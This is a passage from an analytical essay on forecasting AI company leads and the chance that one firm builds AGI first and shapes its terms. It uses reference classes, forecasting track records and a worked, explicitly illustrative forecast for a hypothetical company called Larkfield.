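The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent founders each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If ten copies of a model all succeed or all fail for the same reasons, the chance stays at 10%. Real copies fall somewhere between, because chance affects each run. When *n* copies estimate a quantity and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

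n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.2 can do an enormous amount of work, but they provide only about as much information as five independent opinions. Very good and very bad outcomes both become more likely, because a good method or an undetected flaw spreads to every copy.

Unlike a scientist in the Q-model, an AI system can also change abruptly in ability from one version to the next, so one version's record is a weak guide to its successor. A model's standing falls quickly as newer models pass it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* ranks that model 2nd of 151 at its release in December 2025 and 44th of 242 less than a year later. A forecast about "Claude" or "GPT" should therefore specify whether it concerns one version or every model the company will sell under that name.

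Earlier record-setting models are a better reference class for questions about timing. Of the 12 records from September 2024 to April 2026, only one, by OpenAI's o3, stood for more than six months before another company matched it. That gives a base rate of about 8% for a lead that long. The sample is small, and the cases overlap, since Gemini 3 Pro ended four of the leads at once. They also come from a period when people still did most of the research.

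### When AI does the research

The best argument for expecting longer leads is that AI now helps to build AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reports that this time was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached 27 hours for the best public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. It now doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer, but METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

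Research also requires judgment about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work each time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, and models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. These are strong results, but eight problems don't cover all of AI research, and choices that work in small experiments may fail in a very large training run. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space.

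Feedback of this kind need not make a lead last longer. Suppose that every company speeds up in the same way when its models reach a given level. A company three months behind the leader will then reach each level three months later, however fast progress becomes. What grows is the difference in ability at any one time:

gap in points = points of progress per year × lead in years

At 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If progress becomes four times as fast, the same lead equals 14 points, or a year of progress at today's rate. That could partly support both sides of the 2008 debate. Rivals would still be close behind in time, as Hanson expected, but the leader might briefly be far more capable than anyone else, as Yudkowsky expected. How much that matters depends on whether the leader can do something lasting with its advantage in three months.

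The lead, measured in months, also grows if the leader gains more from its AI than a rival would at the same level. If the leader works 50% faster than its rival for a year, it makes 18 months of progress at the rival's pace, and a three-month lead becomes nine months. The leader could gain more if it has more chips or keeps its best models for its own researchers.

Computing power limits how far the feedback can go. In a research project that spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments to run, making only the first half ten times as fast with AI makes the whole project 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8, times as fast. Choosing better experiments loosens this limit. If the same findings need 2.3 times less computing, as in *TasteVal*, the overall speedup rises to about 3.7 times. Faster research also makes chips more valuable, which favours companies and countries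 that already have many of them.

Ideas and tools also spread. Researchers change employers, companies learn from one another's products, and open-weight models follow within months. Anthropic sells the public access to Fable 5.2 for $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), so it doesn't keep most of the model's usefulness to itself. Rivals have similar tools, and OpenAI's best model is about as capable as Anthropic's on the index. Amodei has proposed a wait between models, which would further slow the feedback in any company that observed it.

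Most of these limits weaken if companies stop releasing their best models. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from a model that the public could not use, so the comparison of public leads already omits some of the most capable systems. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one has been using its model internally for research for six months and the other for two weeks. The index would show a tie, even though the first company's research had benefited for much longer.

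## How to turn the evidence into a forecast

A forecaster wants to estimate how likely a hypothetical AI company, Larkfield, is to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. Larkfield is three years old, its last two models both set records, and four rivals are within a few months of it. The forecaster needs a starting probability and could get one from any of at least three reference classes.

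About 2.6% of seed-funded startups reach a valuation of $1 billion, and of some 700 AI companies at that level, three hold more than 40% of the combined value. Multiplying 2.6% by 3/700 gives a startup such as Larkfield roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of joining that top group.

Larkfield is also a leading firm in a new industry. Nobody seems to have counted how often early leaders make their industry's decisive advance. If there are eight leaders, and an outsider makes the advance half the time, each leader has about a 6% chance.

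Finally, Larkfield belongs to the class of leading AI developers. This class has no completed cases, so the rate has to come from forecasts. *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, also lists a question about who will develop the first AGI. Forecasters gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%, an average of 27%.

| Reference class | Larkfield's chance of building AGI first |
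|---|---|
| Seed-funded startups | 0.003% (1 in 9,000, times 27%) |
| Leading firms in a new industry | 6% |
| Leading AI developers | 27% |

The highest figure is 9,000 times the lowest, although all three describe the same company. Every actor belongs to many classes, and no rule picks out the correct one. This is called the *reference-class problem*. Some choices are still clearly worse than others. For example, the startup class works well for a founder who has only a plan but poorly for a company that already leads its field.

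The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of reference class. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI company dominates the economy five years after AGI at 5%. If the first company to build AGI would be the one to dominate, a typical leader with a 27% chance of building it first has about a 1.4% chance of dominating (27% of 5%).

### Whether AI has a usable reference class

Some critics think that no reference class is suitable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a good record of past judgments. For asteroid impacts, scientists can combine thousands of observed small impacts with well-understood physics. For extinction from AI, the essay argues,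 there are no similar events and no reliable theory, so the forecasts are guesses. The forecasts also vary widely, as guesses would. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on political and economic questions) put it at 0.38%.

The objection is weaker for a question about one company's influence, because firms have led new industries many times. It is strong again if the question is whether a company will dominate the whole world economy, which none has ever done.

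The essay also quotes a reply from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so a Greek exit looked unique. But it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and there are past cases of each. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere treats a new startup the same way. He would look at the success rates of startups, of all new businesses and of startups founded by one's friends. He would also consider one's own record in life and an estimate built up from the separate steps to success.

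The method of combining such rates matters when they are far apart. With equal weights, the plain average of Larkfield's three probabilities is 11%. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9%. The plain average makes sense if one class is right and we don't know which, and the geometric mean if all three are noisy estimates of the same quantity. One badly chosen class can ruin the geometric mean, though. Without the startup class, the two methods give 16.5% and 13%, so dropping a class that leaves out known facts matters more than the choice of average.

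### How low the starting probability should be

Many people feel that any claim of vast personal influence should start with a probability close to zero. Robin Hanson proposed a precise form of this intuition, which Yudkowsky (2013) calls a *leverage penalty* in *Pascal's Muggle*. Under this penalty, the starting probability is inversely proportional to the number of people the actor would affect.

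The argument is about counting. Suppose that at most ten people can share sole responsibility for an event, and that at most ten such events can decide any one person's fate. Someone picked at random then has at most this chance of being responsible for the fate of X people:

100 / X

For the world's 8 billion people, that is 1 in 80 million.

Yudkowsky accepts the penalty, for want of a better idea, but denies that it requires modesty. In his own, far larger example, the universe could one day hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the 100 billion humans who have ever lived determine whether it does. The penalty puts the chance of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Yet looking around the room gives enough evidence to overcome it, because almost nobody else in that future would see such a room. In general, he argues, the evidence about one's position only has to be as rare as the influence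 one claims. He also warns against placing oneself in the reference class of "deluded people who think they're important", because someone who dismisses all further evidence as more delusion can never leave it.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers the objection that a claim is too wild. His example is a founder who says, "My startup is going to be the next Google." Very few startups become Googles, so the founder bears a burden of proof and has to say what makes this one different. The size of that burden depends on the starting point, so Karnofsky compares several. He gives a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in history, while a simple count of past and future centuries gives between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the burden is very heavy. He gives the narrower claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 a chance of more than 10%. A method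 based mainly on how long people have been trying to build it gives 8%, so the burden from that starting point is light.

Both arguments look different once the actor already leads a field. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one person's decisions will settle how AI turns out for everybody, and an 80% chance that this person would be one of ten known heads of companies and governments. For someone picked at random from 8 billion people, the probability is about 1 in 160 billion. For one of the ten, it is

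0.05 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.4%

A public fact has raised the probability by a factor of 640 million, so the penalty hardly limits a forecast about a known leader. It is a much more serious obstacle for an unknown founder whose main evidence is confidence, since founders who fail are usually confident too.

Under the counting argument, the probabilities for all candidates still can't add up to more than 5% if only one person can be decisive and there is a 5% chance that anyone is. A forecaster who gives each of the ten leaders a 10% chance implies that someone certainly will be. Karnofsky's question also has a second part here, because Larkfield's records distinguish it from thousands of startups, but its four closest rivals have much the same achievements.

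### How forecasts of AI have scored

Forecasters also need to know how far to trust their own forecasts and other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

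The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found the same tendency. It scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The table combines examples from both reviews.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
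| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did | It did so in July 2025 |

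An expert panel made a similar mistake at the end of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less certain than it looks from the percentages.

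These five misses are related, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence for a bias. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he often forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. Anyone who doubted the new trend would have been too low on nearly every question. Todd also erred by expecting test scores to rise by equal amounts. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a slow start can hide rapid progress.

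Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the climate ones.

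In the tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. For a question about the pace of AI, a sensible forecaster would extend the recent trend, compare the result with the median of a group's forecasts, and need a strong reason to depart far from either.

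### The right trend and the wrong company

An accurate forecast of the pace of AI can still be wrong about who will control it. The clearest evidence comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. But the scenario gave one fictional company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and the self-assessment put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The typical lead on Epoch AI's index has been longer, about three and a half months, but that is still near the bottom of the predicted range.

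The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, found the same weakness. Of its 69 predictions since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. One recurring failure was "picking the right trend and the wrong protagonist", as with a prediction about Apple and on-device AI. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024 that gave half credit for partial successes, those about what the industry would do scored 75%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. The investment and geopolitics groups had only four predictions each, so the difference could be chance.

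*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* rates one of the original predictions as exceeded, but it rejects the idea that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, because Chinese open models were about three to six months behind.

A forecaster can be right about when a technology will arrive without being able to predict who will build it. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI will arrive in 2029. If five companies are equally likely to build it, each still has a 20% chance. The date helps predict which company will build it only when combined with other facts, such as which companies will have enough chips by then. Causes that speed up the whole field, such as cheaper computing and published methods, can also make each company easier to replace.

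A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whose forecast to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. For rare outcomes, a record may never be able to show whom to trust. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares a hypothetical forecaster who knows every true probability with another who differs only in never going below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better. Similarly, someone who gives a 1% chance that a single company will dominate the economy, when the true chance is 1 in 10,000, can still have an excellent record.

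### Questions that never resolve

A forecast needs an outcome that people can check, and counterfactual impact doesn't have one. If Larkfield builds AGI in 2030, nobody will observe the world in which Larkfield didn't exist.

Forecasters could try to get round this with conditional forecasts, estimating how likely strict safety standards are if Larkfield is first and if another company is. But the difference between the two estimates need not be an effect of which company is first, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In his example, the Democrats may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after their victory doesn't show that they caused it.

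The same could happen with Larkfield. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments restrict the supply of chips, which would favour Larkfield and also make strict standards more likely:

| | Chance that Larkfield is first | Chance of strict standards, whoever is first |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict chips | 40% | 40% |
| Governments do not restrict chips | 10% | 5% |

In this example, Larkfield has no effect on standards, but strict standards follow in 33% of the cases where it is first and 19% of those where it isn't. The difference disappears when we compare cases with the same chip policy. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could make many such comparisons with little effort. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through. The method still fails if an important factor is missing from the list. According to Alexander, AI systems now match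 or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but in tests about a year ago they did noticeably worse on conditional ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can forecast what a change will cause. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see its actual effect. Success there would be encouraging but might not carry over to forecasts about companies, whose rivals aren't bound by fixed rules as players in a game are.

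For real companies, forecasters can ask about observable facts that bear on how replaceable the actor is.

| What to record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lead: time until another company has a model that scores as high | How long the public would have waited for that level of ability | Companies may hold back their best models |
| Number of close rivals: companies within, say, six months | How many others could take over | Rivals may depend on the leader's work or on the same suppliers |
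| Time to replication: time until another team reproduces a specific result | How hard one contribution is to replace | Copying is easier than discovering |

The first of these is already a forecasting question, at least for countries. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks for the American lead on several AI tests on 1 January 2027. Only 11 people had answered it, so its median would deserve little weight.

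Counting rivals requires a definition of one. Sempere and his colleagues call a laboratory "leading" if, in the last two years, it has trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to then. This definition includes newcomers that a fixed list of names would miss, but it is too broad for judging who could replace the leader within months. Newcomers do matter, since Metaculus forecasters, on another question, gave about even odds that there would be two or more new leading laboratories.

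Some questions will still require judgment, such as whether a rival would have made the same choice. The *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that agrees in advance to give a subjective verdict. The panel would still be open to hindsight bias unless it wrote down the rivals' prospects beforehand.

### A forecast for Larkfield

One question specific enough to forecast is whether Larkfield will build AGI by the end of 2031, stay ahead of every rival for at least 12 months, and during that lead set terms of use that still govern most use of AGI at the end of 2034. The terms count as counterfactual impact only if a panel also thinks the next company would not have set them. All the inputs below are illustrative.

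**Someone builds AGI in time.** Take this to be 50%.

**Larkfield is first.** The two relevant reference classes give 6% and 27%, an average of 16.5%. Larkfield's last two records might suggest that its odds are three times those of a typical leader, but some of that success was luck. If the luck share is one half, and skill and luck multiply as in the Q-model, we should expect only the square root of the advantage to last, a factor of about 1.7. The odds rise from 0.198 to 0.342, a probability of about 25%. Without the discount for luck, the probability would be 37%.

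**The lead survives 12 months.** When rivals are this close, the replacement rate is easier to express as r, the expected number of times a year that a rival matches the leader. If matches arrive at a constant rate, the chance that none arrives in a year is e^(−r), so the chance of replacement is 1 − e^(−r).

| Expected matches a year (r) | Chance that a rival matches Larkfield within a year | Chance that the lead survives 12 months |
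|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

The recent median lead of about three and a half months implies an r of roughly 2.4. At that constant rate, 30% of leads should have lasted more than six months, but only one of 12 did. Rivals release new models fairly regularly, so long leads may be even rarer than the formula implies. But the company that builds AGI might use it to pull away, or keep it secret. If there is an 80% chance that r stays near 2 and a 20% chance that it falls to 0.1, the probability that the lead lasts is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.905, or 29%.

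**The effect persists and is Larkfield's own.** Say there is a 60% chance that the terms last until the end of 2034, and a two-thirds chance that the next company would have set different ones. Multiplying the two gives 40%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so we can multiply them:

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.29 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4%

Nearly two thirds of this total comes from the scenario in which rivals fall far behind, although that scenario has only a 20% chance. The answer would be 0.7% if r were certain to be 2, and 4.5% if r were certain to be 0.1.

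Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Input | Values tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected matches a year | 4 to 0.1 | 0.1% to 4.5% |
| Starting chance that Larkfield is first | 6% to 27% | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Chance that someone builds AGI by the end of 2031 | 30% to 80% | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| Chance that the effect lasts and is Larkfield's own | 20% to 60% | 0.7% to 2.2% |
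| Luck share | 80% to 0% | 1.1% to 2.1% |

Varying the rate at which rivals catch up changes the forecast about fifty-fold, while no other input changes it more than about four-fold. Whether Larkfield's founders are geniuses or merely lucky changes it least. The catch-up rate has such a large effect partly because its range is so wide, but that range is realistic, since nobody knows whether AGI would keep the race close or end it.

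The forecast would be about 0.01% if every input were at its least favourable value, and about 23% if every input were at its most favourable. The inputs are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction, but the catch-up rate alone can move the forecast from 0.1% to 4.5%, so a reasonable range is about 0.1% to 5%. The forecast implies a 2.9% chance if someone builds AGI in time. As a rough check, a quarter of Metaculus's 5% for a company that dominates the economy is about 1.3%. It makes sense for Larkfield's figure to be higher, because setting lasting terms for one technology takes less than dominating an economy.

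We can now use the observable substitutes to update the forecast. If a rival matches Larkfield's next model within six weeks, the chance of the scenario in which rivals fall behind drops from 20% to just over 1%, and the forecast drops to 0.7%. If nobody matches the model for six months, that chance rises to 39% and the forecast to 2.2%. Both updates assume that the race for AGI will go the way the race for ordinary models is going now. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of that should move the forecast about half as far.
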